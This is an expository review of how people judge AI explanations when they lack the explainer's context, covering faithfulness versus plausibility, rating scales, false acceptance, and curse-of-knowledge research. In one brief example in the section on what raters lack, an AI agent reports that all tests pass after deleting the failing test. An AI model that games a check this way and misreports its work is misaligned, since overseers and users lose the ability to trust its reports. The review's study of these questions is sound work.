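# How people judge explanations from AI systems when they lack the explainer's context

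## What a rater can judge without the explainer's context, and how it is measured

An explanation from an AI system is text, a picture or a list of factors that gives reasons for the system's output. Researchers often evaluate these explanations by asking people to judge them, but those people usually know less than the explainer. Suppose a tenant uploads a 60-page lease and asks a chatbot whether she may sublet her flat. The chatbot says she may, and explains that clause 14 permits subletting with the landlord's written consent. Someone who has never read the lease then rates the explanation from 1 to 5.

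This second person, the rater, can judge whether the explanation addresses the question and whether the conclusion would follow if clause 14 reads as described, but not whether clause 14 exists or whether clause 22 withdraws the permission for furnished flats. The missing context is whatever the explainer has and the rater lacks. Here the explainer is the model, which had the whole lease. A rater can easily give a clear, relevant paragraph a 4 or 5 without noticing that anything is missing.

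### What raters lack

In the lease example, the rater lacks the source material. In principle, this is the easiest kind of missing context to supply, because someone could give the rater the document. But reading 60 pages to check one sentence is the work the tenant wanted to avoid.

Missing expertise is harder to supply. *T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of explanations for specialist tasks, developed with doctors, astronomers and psychologists. One example concerns sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. An experienced clinician estimating the risk of sepsis gives much more weight to advanced age and raised temperature than to the patient's demeanour. A model can reach the right prediction from demeanour alone. A lay rater with the full patient record can still find an explanation based on demeanour sensible, because they do not know which facts matter.

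A rater can also lack access to the model's internals. Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan and the explanation cites the applicant's debts. The applicant can confirm the debts, and an accountant can confirm that they are a good reason to refuse, but neither can see the computation behind the refusal. The explainer may not be able to see it either. Whether a separate program produced the explanation or the model wrote it about itself, someone still has to show that it matches the computation.

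The last gap in a rater's context is the history of the work. An AI agent, meaning a model that carries out a task over many steps with software tools, might report that it has repaired a program and that all tests now pass, when it had deleted the failing test. A reader who did not watch the work would not know this from the report. A log may record the deletion, but someone has to read it. *AI alignment is a human problem*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists limited attention and throughput alongside limited expertise among five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI.

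### Four properties that one score can blur

A rating of 4 out of 5 for the lease explanation could mean that the rater found it satisfying, understood it, believes the answer is correct, or thinks it reports how the model reached that answer. An explanation can have any of these properties without the others. For example, the model may have answered yes because most leases in its training data allow subletting, and cited clause 14 afterwards. If clause 14 does permit subletting and nothing else in the lease interferes, the explanation is clear and its answer is right, but it misdescribes what produced the answer. If the model instead relied on clause 14 and overlooked clause 22, the explanation is accurate about the model but the tenant gets a wrong answer.

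Researchers call the accuracy of an explanation about the model its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They argue that human judgment cannot measure faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to check the explanation would not need it. They also reject better decisions by users as evidence of faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights words in a text as the supposed reasons for its output. It highlights random content words when the output is correct and random punctuation when the output is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust outputs with sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights are unrelated to how the system decided.

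*Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) gives another way to show that plausibility and faithfulness are independent. Replacing the system behind an explanation without changing the text leaves the explanation equally plausible, but can completely change how faithful it is.

Asking raters for several scores does not necessarily separate the properties either. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), people scored explanations in 30 scenarios on completeness, trust, understandability, overall satisfaction and several other qualities, and most of the scores rose and fell together. Explanations that are good in one respect may tend to be good in the others, or people may form one general impression and base every score on it. The ratings alone are not enough to tell which.

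### Ways of measuring

Rating scales are cheap and many studies use them. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, wrote one that later researchers keep borrowing, the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. They define satisfaction as the degree to which users "feel that they understand" the system. The user agrees or disagrees, on five points, with eight statements about the explanation:

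- I understand from it how the system works
- it is satisfying
- it has sufficient detail
- it seems complete
- it tells me how to use the system
- it is useful to my goals
- it shows me how accurate the system is
- it lets me judge when to trust the system and when not to

The last two matter most for a rater who lacks context. Someone who has not read the lease can strongly agree that the explanation lets him judge when to trust the model, even when it does not, and the scale would still correctly record how he feels.

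The scale has less evidence behind it than its popularity might suggest. Hoffman and colleagues asked 35 practitioners, at a meeting of a US defence research programme on explainable AI, which of nine draft statements were essential, and dropped one about irrelevant details because many found it confusing. People answered the items consistently (Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of this, was 0.86). To test whether the scale separates good explanations from bad ones, the team had eight volunteers rate deliberately good and bad accounts of such things as cruise control. The good accounts averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00, a large gap that missed the conventional threshold for significance with so few people. Eight five-point items can total at most 40, so the volunteers presumably filled in a longer form. Because the bad accounts were sparse and padded with irrelevant details as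 well as partly wrong, the test doesn't show whether a rater would mark down a false explanation that reads well. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues later published the whole set of measures in a journal, in *Measures for explainable AI* (2023). The scale is still in use, and *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) reprints all eight items from its own user study.

Comprehension questions test whether the reader has learned anything. For the lease, a question could be whose consent the tenant needs and in what form. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) used a harder test. In the study, 189 people chose the best age to claim US Social Security payments in ten practice cases. One third got explanations that reflected the rules behind the best choice, one third got "placebic" explanations, written to contain no new information, and one third got none. Everyone then solved ten new cases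 unaided. People given the informative explanations made smaller errors than those given the empty ones, although the two groups reported the same satisfaction. The benefit over no explanation was less certain. The informative group earned larger accuracy bonuses than the group with no explanations, but its average error was not significantly smaller. In an earlier study using chess puzzles, *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), the same researchers found that useful explanations raised scores, but people were no more satisfied with them than with empty ones.

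In an accept-or-reject test, the rater sees an answer with its explanation and decides whether the answer is right, which the experimenter already knows. This test comes closest to what the tenant has to do, and it measures how often people accept wrong answers, which no satisfaction scale can. However, it requires answers that somebody has already checked, and it doesn't measure faithfulness. Some studies collect both accept-or-reject decisions and satisfaction ratings. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024), for example, participants assessed eight AI answers before filling in the Hoffman scale.

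Simulation tests focus on the model rather than its answer. A reader uses an explanation to predict what the model will do, often on inputs new to the reader, and the experimenter compares the predictions with the model's real outputs. The usual scores measure how much the explanation improves the predictions. A reader who learns from the lease explanation that the model looks for a consent clause should be able to predict its answer for a lease without one. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes this as a shift from internal faithfulness to usefulness for prediction. Human studies of this kind are hard to scale, so researchers have begun to use language models as the predictors, but these models can bypass the explanation, a problem named in the paper's subtitle.

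No method measures faithfulness directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes proxies that rest on different assumptions and whose conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

### Acceptance, false acceptance and discrimination

An invented example shows why the accept-or-reject test needs more than one number. Raters judge 100 answers, 50 right and 50 wrong, once without explanations and once with them.

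| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 50) | 30 | 40 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 50) | 25 | 35 |
| All answers accepted (of 100) | 55 | 75 |
| Acceptance rate for right answers | 60% | 80% |
| False acceptance rate | 50% | 70% |
| Discrimination | 10 points | 10 points |
| Accuracy of the raters' judgments | 55% | 55% |

With explanations, acceptance rises from 55 answers to 75, and a developer who tracked only acceptance or trust would report a success. But the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers that raters accept, also rises, from 50% to 70%. Discrimination, the acceptance rate for right answers minus the rate for wrong ones, stays at 10 points (60 minus 50, then 80 minus 70). Accuracy, the number of right answers accepted plus wrong answers rejected, stays at 55 (30 + 25, then 40 + 15). The explanations made raters more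 likely to accept answers without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Accuracy stands still here only because half of the answers are right. Let p be the share of right answers, h the acceptance rate for right answers and f the false acceptance rate. Then

accuracy = p × h + (1 − p) × (1 − f).

With the same raters and p at 0.8, accuracy is 58% without explanations (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.5) and 70% with them (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3). Discrimination is still 10 points. When a model is usually right, anything that makes people accept more of its answers can look like better judgment, even though they also accept a larger share of its wrong answers.

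### When ratings and substitute tasks mislead

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports the older experiment, which shows how much these measures can differ. A simulated AI, designed to be right 75% of the time, judged from a photo whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients on a plate. Its "inductive" explanations showed four photos of plates that the AI treated as similar, and its "deductive" explanations listed the ingredients it had recognised.

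The researchers first used a proxy task, a substitute for the real decision that is easier to study. They told 183 people the true fat content and asked them to predict what the AI would decide. These people trusted the inductive AI slightly more than the deductive one (3.55 against 3.40 on a five-point scale), and 62% said they would rather work with it. They predicted correctly 64% of the time with either style. In the second experiment, 102 people had to judge the plates for themselves, and 65 of them had both the AI's recommendation and its explanations. This time, trust was higher for the deductive AI (3.68 against 3.44), and 63% preferred it.

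Yet the deductive style was riskier. When the AI was wrong, people answered correctly 63% of the time with inductive explanations and 48% with deductive ones. The question had only two possible answers, so everyone who erred gave the AI's wrong answer, which puts false acceptance at 37% and 52%. When the AI was right, people agreed with it 78% and 81% of the time. Discrimination, the difference between how often people agreed with the AI when it was right and when it was wrong, was therefore 41 points for the inductive style and 29 for the deductive. Overall accuracy hardly differed, because the AI was right in three cases out of four.

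The proxy task gave no hint that the styles would differ when the AI erred, and it predicted the opposite of people's preference in the real task. Buçinca and colleagues suspect this happened because the proxy task takes more mental effort. People have to study the explanation to predict the AI's decision, but they can judge a plate after only glancing at the recommendation. A small follow-up was consistent with this idea. When 11 people did the real task while thinking aloud, which presumably made them attend more closely, 8 preferred the inductive style again. That sample is too small to establish a mechanism, but the researchers report that they repeated both online experiments and got the same main results.

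People who saw the explanations judged 74% of plates correctly, compared with 68% for people who saw only the AI's recommendation. The AI was right 75% of the time, so some of that gain could have come from accepting its recommendations more often.

In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) studied this question using explanations written by language models. They trained a program to forecast a household's weekly electricity use and calculated how much each input contributed to each forecast. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, turned those figures into prose of a kind that had scored well for plausibility and coherence in the group's earlier work. The same two models then acted as raters in five experiments, making 2,730 judgments. No humans took part, and newer models have long since surpassed both.

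In four of the experiments, raters either estimated the size of a forecast's error or predicted how the forecast would move if an input changed. The prose did not significantly improve their accuracy in any of the four. In one error-estimation task, raters were right 41.7% of the time with the figures alone and 39.2% with the prose added. The intervals are wide enough that the prose could still have moderately helped or harmed accuracy.

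In one experiment, a placebo test, raters saw either the correct explanation or a mismatched one written for a different week. Average confidence on a five-point scale was 3.81 with no explanation, 3.95 with the correct one and 3.90 with the mismatched one. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the mere presence of text raises confidence. The data give some support for this, but the rise for mismatched explanations fell just short of significance (p = .051).

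The clearest result came from the fifth experiment. The researchers corrupted the inputs for some weeks so that the forecasts became unreliable, and asked the raters to sort reliable forecasts from unreliable ones. With explanations, the raters accepted 98.3% of the reliable forecasts, up from 95.0%, and 85% of the unreliable ones, up from 70%. Discrimination therefore fell from 25 points to about 13, whereas in the invented example it stayed the same. The explanations described the calculated contributions accurately, and this correct account of what a forecast was based on made it sound reasonable even when the data were corrupted.

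Lukassen and colleagues think the effect may be larger in people, because they believe people are more susceptible to fluent text. This is a guess, since the experiment has not been run with people. The result so far comes from two older models, one household and one way of corrupting data.

### Why agreement among raters proves little

Researchers often have several people rate each explanation and report how well they agree. High agreement shows that the ratings are reliable, meaning that another rater of the same kind would probably give a similar score. It does not show that the ratings are valid, meaning that they measure what they are supposed to measure. If five people who had not read the lease rated the lease explanation, they would all see a clear paragraph that cites a clause and accept the answer. They would agree perfectly but all be wrong, because none of them would know about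 clause 22.

More raters help only when their mistakes are independent. If five people are each right 70% of the time and err independently, a majority vote is right about 84% of the time. If they all err on the same cases because they haven't seen the same page, the majority is right 70% of the time, however many raters there are.

People can also agree more about explanations in a format where they find fewer errors. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people GPT-5's reasoning in six formats. They asked which step supplied an important supporting fact, and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. In a separate task, participants looked for an error that the researchers had planted. The format that gave the answer almost directly had the highest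 agreement, 0.48, and people located 60% of its planted errors. With plain step-by-step reasoning, agreement was 0.07, close to chance, but people located 95.5% of the errors. A researcher who chose the format with the highest agreement would therefore have passed over the one in which people found the most errors. The results don't show that agreement gets in the way of finding errors, because the two figures come from different questions about different problems.

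## People who know the answer: the tapping study and its successors

An explainer who has read the whole lease could mention clause 22, but only if they realise the reader needs it. Psychologists have studied this side of the problem in people since the 1970s. They find that people who know something tend to overestimate how much others know or will understand, which they call the curse of knowledge. The tendency appears in many experiments, but its size varies greatly between tasks.

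### The tapping study

The best-known demonstration comes from Elizabeth Newton's Stanford dissertation, *The rocky road from actions to intentions* (1990). One participant, the tapper, tapped the rhythm of a well-known song on a table, and another, the listener, tried to name the song. Before each guess, the tapper predicted how likely it was to be right. Tappers predicted a success rate of about 50%, but listeners named only 3 of the 120 songs (2.5%).

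Tapping conveys a song's rhythm but not its pitches, and many songs have similar rhythms. Someone tapping "Happy Birthday" hears the melody and the words in her head, while the listener hears only knocks. On the usual interpretation, the tapper cannot ignore the tune when she imagines what the listener hears.

Newton's dissertation was never published, and most people know it through retellings that differ in some details. Temple Law's *BRAIN LESSONS*, an article for lawyers, says that listeners identified 3 of 120 songs, while tappers had predicted 50%. Gizmodo describes about fifty students who each tapped a song of their own choice, which would not add up to 120 songs. Other accounts mention a fixed list of 25 songs. Researchers also cite the study second-hand. Loewenstein, Moore and Weber (2006), in *Misperceiving the value of information in predicting the performance of others*, take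 it from a 1996 book chapter and report only that the tappers thought their clues were obvious and that listeners rarely found the tune easy to identify.

A direct replication of the tapping study is hard to find. The gap between 2.5% and 50% is unlikely to be due to chance, but the exact numbers are less reliable than those from a published and repeated experiment.

The usual retellings also leave out what people would have predicted if they had heard the tapping without knowing the song. They might also have expected listeners to do better than 2.5%, simply because naming a tune sounds easy. Only the difference between their predictions and the tappers' would show the effect of knowing the song.

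### From hindsight to the curse of knowledge

Research on the bias began with Baruch Fischhoff's *Hindsight Is Not Equal to Foresight* (1975). Fischhoff gave people descriptions of little-known historical events and several ways each might have ended. He told some of them which ending had occurred, then asked everyone to estimate how likely each ending had been. People who had learned an ending rated it as more likely than people who had not, even when Fischhoff asked them to answer as they would have without the knowledge, or as other people without it would.

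The first of these errors, which psychologists call hindsight bias, concerns people's earlier selves, before they knew the outcome. The second concerns other people and is the one that matters for explanations. Fischhoff also found that people were largely unaware that knowing the outcome had changed their answers.

The economists Camerer, Loewenstein and Martin Weber gave the curse of knowledge its name. Their 1989 paper, *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, tested a common assumption in economic models, that a better-informed person can work out what a less-informed person would think. One group of participants read reports on several companies and guessed each company's earnings. A second group, who had the same reports but also knew the actual earnings, then traded an asset for each company. Each asset's value was the average of the first group's guesses.

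Suppose the first group guesses that a company earned $2.00 a share, and it actually earned $3.00. The asset is worth $2.00, because its value depends only on the guesses, so a trader who knows the true figure should ignore it. If she values the asset at $2.40, her estimate is 40% of the way from the correct value to the actual earnings, and that percentage measures her bias. The traders in the study made errors in this direction even though ignoring the actual earnings would have made them more money.

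The researchers also asked people to predict the guesses without trading, and found a larger bias. They estimated that trading reduced it by about half, which in the invented example would lower the valuation from $2.40 to $2.20. Someone who values an asset wrongly in a market can lose money to someone who values it better, and prices reflect the judgment of both. A person writing an explanation alone has no such check, so the larger bias found in individuals is probably the better guide.

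### How large the misjudgment is

The 2006 experiments by Loewenstein and colleagues include the comparison that the tapping story lacks. The researchers showed 66 business students short clips that alternated between two nearly identical pictures, separated by a white flash. In one pair, the only difference was the shadow of a helicopter. Most people fail to see such a change until someone points it out, and then it seems obvious. The students predicted how many of their classmates would spot the change unaided, and earned up to $10 for an accurate prediction.

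About 20% of students who had no help spotted the change. Without help, students predicted on average that 30% of their classmates would see it, but after being told what changed, they predicted 58%. Being told the answer added 28 percentage points to an overestimate that was already 10 points. Each student made both kinds of prediction, on different clips, so differences between groups of students cannot explain the result.

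Students who worked out the answer themselves also overestimated how many others would. The 13 who found the change predicted that 63% of their classmates would see it too, while the 53 who didn't find it predicted 22%, which was almost exactly right. The successful students had some experience of how hard the search was, but they seem to have taken their own success as typical.

In another experiment by the same team, 99 people predicted how long someone else would take to solve a puzzle that depended on a single insight. The half who had seen the solution predicted 216 seconds on average, and the rest predicted 281. The fourteen people who attempted the puzzle took an average of 422 seconds, which is an underestimate because eight of them had not finished at the ten-minute limit.

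Most of the error in this study was present without the solution. People who had not seen the solution underestimated the solver's time by 141 seconds, and those who had seen it predicted 65 seconds less than that group. The payment rule may have contributed to the underestimates, since predictors earned more for longer predictions but nothing if they exceeded the solver's time. However, both groups faced the same rule, so it does not easily explain the difference between them.

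Trivia questions produced a much smaller effect. Tullis and Feder (2022), in *The "curse of knowledge" when predicting others' knowledge*, report four experiments from the University of Arizona. In the first, 131 students answered 40 general knowledge questions. After each one, they saw the correct answer and estimated what percentage of other students would know it without having studied it. They then went through the same questions twice more. The true percentages came from 100 students who had answered the questions earlier without feedback. On average, 44% of them knew the answer.

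The students' own scores rose from 43% in the first round to 88% in the third, but their estimates of what others would know rose only from 53% to 57%. If they had assumed that others knew whatever they knew, the estimates would have risen by 45 points instead of 4. Their instructions were to think of people who had not studied the questions, and they mostly managed to do so.

| What people predicted | True figure | Prediction without the answer | Prediction with the answer |
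|---|---|---|---|
| Tapped songs that a listener would name (Newton) | 2.5% | not given in the usual accounts | about 50% |
| Classmates who would spot a change between pictures (Loewenstein and colleagues) | 20% | 30% | 58% |
| Time another person would need for a puzzle (Loewenstein and colleagues) | at least 422 seconds | 281 seconds | 216 seconds |
| Students who would know a trivia answer (Tullis and Feder) | 44% | not measured in this experiment | 53% after one round, 57% after three |

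The type of problem probably accounts for part of the spread. The solution to an insight puzzle looks obvious once someone has seen it, which hides how hard it was to find. A surprising trivia answer can have the opposite effect, because the person who learns it may realise that few others would have known it. Loewenstein and colleagues point to earlier work in which learning trivia answers often helped people predict what others would know, and they warn against generalising their results too widely.

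Even in the first round of the trivia experiment, students saw the answer before they made their estimate. The 9-point overestimate in that round could therefore come from knowing the answer or from a general tendency to overestimate what others know. The experiment isolates only the effect of learning the answers more thoroughly, which was small.

The evidence is weakest for simple stories about what someone believes. In Birch and Bloom (2007), *The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs*, students read about Vicki, whose sister moves her violin while she is away. Vicki does not know about the move, so she should look where she left it. Compared with students who did not know the violin's new location, those who did thought Vicki more likely to look there. The effect was weaker when the new location was a less plausible place for her to look.

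Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014) retested this result in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?* They ran seven experiments with large samples and could not reproduce it reliably. They estimated the true effect at less than half the size Birch and Bloom had reported, and questioned whether the influence of plausibility matters much in everyday life.

This failure does not undo the findings about puzzles and pictures. A reader of the violin story can use the simple rule that people look for things where they left them, but there is no such rule for estimating how many classmates will notice a missing shadow. Writing an explanation is closer to estimating what classmates will notice. An explainer may know that the tenant has not read the lease and still have to guess which sentences will be clear to her.

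### Speakers, experts and beginners

In most of these experiments, one person predicts how another will do on a task, and the two never communicate. Fewer studies test whether wrong predictions lead to bad explanations.

In *Speakers' Overestimation of Their Effectiveness* (Keysar and Henly, 2002), speakers said ambiguous sentences aloud and tried to convey one of the possible meanings. With "she hit the man with the umbrella", for instance, a speaker might want the listener to understand that the man had the umbrella. When the speakers then judged whether the listener had understood, they thought so more often than the listener actually had.

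The experiment also included people who overheard the speakers and knew which meaning they intended. These people did not consistently overestimate how well the speakers had conveyed it. This counts against the simplest account of the curse, that knowing the answer is enough to produce the error. The speakers apparently overestimated how much their own pauses and stresses helped listeners. If the same is true of written explanations, a colleague who knows the subject but did not write the text may judge its clarity better than the writer does. This would need testing, because ambiguous spoken sentences are very different from a written paragraph about a lease.

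*The Curse of Expertise* (1999), by Pamela Hinds, examines expertise gained over time rather than knowledge of a single answer. Hinds asked people with different amounts of experience to estimate how long beginners would take to complete a task. The experts underestimated the time, and their estimates were less accurate than those of people with intermediate experience. Loewenstein and colleagues, who describe the task as learning the basics of a telephone headset, suggest that the people who know a product best may be the wrong ones to write its manual.

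Hinds also tried to correct the experts' predictions, for example by prompting them to recall their own difficulties as beginners, but they still underestimated how long beginners would take. People with intermediate skill may predict better because they know the task but learned it recently enough to remember what was hard. However, the study measured predicted times, and someone can misjudge how long a beginner will need and still write clear instructions.

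In *Bothered by Abstraction*, Hinds, Patterson and Pfeffer (2001) had experts and beginners explain an electronic wiring task to people who had never done it. The experts made more abstract and advanced statements, and the beginners made more concrete ones. Learners taught by beginners did better on the task they had been taught, but those taught by experts did better on a different task in the same field.

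An expert's explanation therefore had a benefit that the beginner's lacked, even though it helped less at first. Which is better depends on what the learner has to do next. A tenant who wants to know whether she may sublet her current flat needs a concrete explanation, while one who will sign several leases over the years might gain more from an account of how consent clauses usually work. A test that stops after the first task would miss this benefit.

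### Why knowledge distorts the prediction

One explanation is that people start from their own view and adjust it too little. The tapper hears "Happy Birthday" in her head, reminds herself that the listener does not, and lowers her estimate of how likely the listener is to name the song, but not by enough. A closely related explanation is that people fail to suppress what they know.

Another explanation is that people mistake familiarity for obviousness. A question that someone has seen before is easier to read and think about, and they take this ease as a sign that the question is easy for everybody. If so, seeing the question beforehand should be enough to make it seem easy for everybody, even without knowing the answer.

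Birch, Brosseau-Liard and colleagues (2017) tested that prediction in *A 'Curse of Knowledge' in the Absence of Knowledge?* Students who had seen a set of questions on an earlier date, without learning the answers, estimated that more of their peers would know the answers than students who had not seen the questions did. The students who had seen the questions had no answers to set aside, so a failure to set them aside cannot explain their higher estimates. Such a failure could still add to the error when people do know the answer.

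As a third explanation, Tullis and Feder propose that learning removes the evidence people use to judge difficulty. Suppose 80% of students can answer one question and only 10% can answer another. Before studying, a typical student answers the first in a few seconds and gets the second wrong, so she can tell from her own experience which is harder. After three rounds of study, she answers both correctly and quickly. She may remember that others have not studied, but she can no longer tell from her own performance which question they will find harder.

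To test this, the researchers needed to separate two kinds of accuracy. Calibration is whether a person's estimates are too high or too low on average. Resolution is whether the person can tell easy questions from hard ones, measured as the correlation between each student's estimates and the true percentages. Someone can be perfectly calibrated and have no resolution, such as by answering 44% to every question.

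Both got modestly worse as the students learned. The average overestimate rose from 9 points to 12, and the correlation fell from 0.55 to 0.49. Resolution may matter more for an explainer, because a teacher who thinks everything is slightly easier than it is can slow down throughout, while one who cannot tell the hard parts from the easy ones does not know where to slow down.

Tullis and Feder then looked at two cues a student could use to estimate a question's difficulty: whether she had answered it correctly and how long she had taken. They calculated how well these cues predicted the questions' true difficulty and how closely the student's estimates followed the cues. If people rely too heavily on their own experience, their estimates should follow the cues more closely than true difficulty does, and learning should widen that gap.

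In the first round, the students relied too much on their own experience. As they learned the answers, their accuracy and speed became much less useful as cues, because almost every answer was correct and the average time had fallen from 10.6 seconds to 4.2. The students' reliance on these cues fell even faster than the cues' usefulness. They seem to have noticed that their own performance was no longer a useful guide, but they had nothing to replace it with, and their estimates became noisier.

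This counts against the idea that people become worse predictors because they cannot set aside their own view. A later experiment in the series supports the same conclusion, since reducing people's reliance on their own knowledge did not make their predictions more accurate. However, the conclusion applies to trivia, where the effect on average estimates was small. It may not apply to the pictures, where learning the answer nearly doubled the prediction.

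The explanations also overlap, because more than one could apply to the same person. Familiarity would raise all the estimates, which harms calibration, while the loss of cues would mix up their order, which harms resolution. An experiment could separate the explanations by varying whether people had seen a question before and whether they knew its answer, then measuring both the average and the order of their estimates. If familiarity is the cause, seeing the question should raise the estimates even without the answer. If people adjust too little from what they know, only knowing the answer should raise them. If the loss of cues is the cause, showing people a record of their own first attempts should restore their ability to tell hard questions from easy ones.

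### What helps and what does not

The explanations matter because they imply different remedies. If people adjusted too little out of carelessness, a warning or a reward should help, but neither has helped much. Tullis and Feder list several earlier studies in which the bias remained despite such efforts. Pohl and Hell (1996) warned people explicitly about the bias, Damen and colleagues (2020) told them to concentrate on the other person's perspective, and Kennedy (1995) offered rewards and penalties for accounting judgments.

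These failures make more sense if people lack information about their audience. Someone who tries harder to imagine a beginner is still relying only on her own mind. On this view, the useful remedy is evidence of how beginners actually perform.

After every question, the Arizona students learned the correct answer but not how many other students had known it. They came to know the subject better but got slightly worse at judging what other people knew. Many experts are in the same position. A lawyer finds out whether she has read a lease correctly much more often than she finds out whether a tenant has understood her.

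Loewenstein and colleagues tested the more useful kind of feedback. In each of six rounds, 59 new students chose whose earnings from the picture experiment they would share. They could pick someone who had known what changed, for 10 cents, or someone who had not, for free. After each choice they saw that person's prediction and earnings. From the third round on, they also saw the actual percentage of people who had spotted the change.

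The informed predictors were the worse choice, earning 40 cents on average before the fee, compared with $1.17 for the uninformed. The share of students who chose them rose from 22% in the first round to 37% in the second, then fell to 32% in the third and 19% in the sixth. Feedback about the real difficulty seems to have helped, although almost a fifth of students were still paying for worse predictions at the end.

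These students learned whom to trust. They made no predictions of their own, so the experiment does not show that feedback cures the bias in a person who has it. The earlier picture experiment contains a hint that it might. Among students who chose whether to learn the answer only on their last clip, those who learned it predicted 42% and those who did not predicted 50%, so the usual pattern had disappeared. The groups were small and self-selected, so this result could easily be due to chance.

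Real explainers also have a harder task than these students. The researchers point out that the students got clearer feedback than most people ever do, and that writers and teachers work for years on conveying what they know. Feedback also has to come from people who still lack the knowledge, because a test reader who has already heard the answer may make the same error as the writer.

### Whether people see the problem coming

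The bias would do less harm if people knew about it, because they could then ask someone less informed for a second opinion. To examine whether people do know, Loewenstein and colleagues asked another 53 participants in the puzzle experiment to choose whether to be paid the same as a predictor who had seen the solution or one who had not.

These participants expected the informed predictors to earn more, $3.43 compared with $2.77. The informed predictors actually earned less, $1.46 compared with $1.77, though this difference fell just short of the usual threshold for significance. Of the 53 participants, 33 (62%) chose an informed predictor, which is not clearly different from an even split in a group of this size. Their earnings estimates are firmer evidence that people think knowledge helps here.

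In the picture experiment, students could pay 50 cents to learn what had changed before they made a prediction, and 19 of the 66 did. Those 19 predicted on average that 55% of their classmates would see the change, and none of them earned anything. Those who declined predicted 35% on average and earned an average of $1.49. Because students chose whether to pay, part of this difference may come from the kind of person who pays. The researchers controlled which clips came with the answer, so the comparison between clips with and without it is better evidence that the knowledge itself made predictions worse.

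Most students turned the offer down, but it is unclear how many did so because they saw the danger. About 5% accepted when the offer came with the first clip, compared with 40% when it came later. Some of those who refused may have wanted to find the change themselves. The price could also have encouraged students to accept by making the information seem worth buying.

An earlier pilot study avoided that last difficulty. Camerer auctioned the harmful information from the 1989 experiment to 18 people, who could bid a negative price if they would only take it for payment. Most of them offered money at first. After four rounds very few did, and some asked to be paid. People can apparently learn that knowledge hurts their performance, at least when they repeat the same task and lose money on each mistake.

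A company deciding who should write an explanation rarely gets such clear lessons. It will probably choose the person who knows most, and often it should, because a less informed writer may get the facts wrong. The experiments give it reason to doubt an expert who says the text will be clear to everyone, but no reason to prefer an ignorant writer.

### What the audience thinks of the explanation

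All of this research examines how explainers judge their audience, by comparing what a knowledgeable person expects with what other people know, notice or manage to do. Researchers can run a similar comparison with a language model as the explainer, but they can't assume the results would match those for humans, because a model has never been a beginner in the way a person has.

The research provides much less evidence about how the audience judges the explanation. Newton's listeners had to name a song, and a listener who hears only knocking can usually tell that she doesn't recognize it. The tenant gets no such warning if the explainer leaves out clause 22 because its importance seems obvious. The remaining paragraph is shorter and easier to follow, so she may be more satisfied with it than with a complete one. The curse of knowledge can explain why the clause is missing, but only a study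 of readers can show whether they rate the explanation lower because of it.

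## Language models explaining to readers with less knowledge

A language model can answer many questions that its readers cannot, so it might misjudge its audience as human experts do, or worse. Studies since 2025 have found many misjudgments, but many of them seem different from those human experts make.

### GPT-4 writing for three levels of education

In *ELI-WHY*, Joshi, He and colleagues (2025) built a set of 13,392 "why" questions, such as why leaves change colour in the fall. GPT-4 generated the questions from 50 examples, and the researchers kept only those that crowdworkers thought they could answer with some outside help. They then prompted GPT-4 to explain the answers to three kinds of reader: one with an elementary school education, one with a high school education and one with a PhD in the subject of the question.

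In the first human study, the raters played the part of an educator. They were US adults with at least a high school education, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each read a question and an explanation and chose the level it suited, without knowing which level the prompt had named. Three people judged each explanation. Across 400 questions, the majority's choice matched the intended level about 50% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing.

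The match was 79% for explanations that "lay humans" had collected from the web. They were the paper's own authors, who weren't experts in the subjects but knew the purpose of the study. For 40 of the questions, they took graduate explanations from research papers, high school ones from blogs and general websites, and elementary ones from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five. The model therefore wrote three versions, while the people chose from texts already written for different audiences. People who had to write all three versions themselves might not have reached 79%.

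GPT-4's explanations were also sometimes too hard and sometimes too easy for their intended level. The curse of knowledge would lead an explainer to write text that is too hard. Raters did place GPT-4's elementary explanation of blood types, which mentioned antigens, at the high school level. But they also placed a graduate explanation of sweating at high school and a high school explanation of sunrise at elementary. They judged most explanations suitable for a high school reader, whatever the intended level.

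GPT-4's explanations for elementary readers averaged 54 on the Flesch readability scale, a score typical of texts for the last years of high school. Text for fifth-graders scores 90 to 100. The explanations for high school readers averaged 46 and those for graduates 35, both typical of college texts. The formula only counts syllables, words and sentences, so it doesn't measure whether a reader would follow the argument.

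In the second study, people judged the explanations as learners. The groups were adults with no formal qualifications (standing in for the elementary level), adults with a high school education, physics graduates and psychology graduates. Five people in each group judged explanations for each of 40 questions. They started with an explanation from a random level, moved up if it contained nothing new, and moved down if they could not connect the new concept to anything they knew. An explanation counted as informative if it introduced a new concept that the reader could connect to something they knew, and as matched informative if it was also the version for that reader's level.

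| Readers | How GPT-4's explanations did |
|---|---|
| Elementary level | often informative |
| High school | informative about as often as for the elementary group, but well behind the web explanations |
| Graduates in psychology | much less often informative |
| Graduates in physics | lowest, with a matched informative explanation for 19% of questions |
| All groups | web explanations about 20% more informative, in relative terms |

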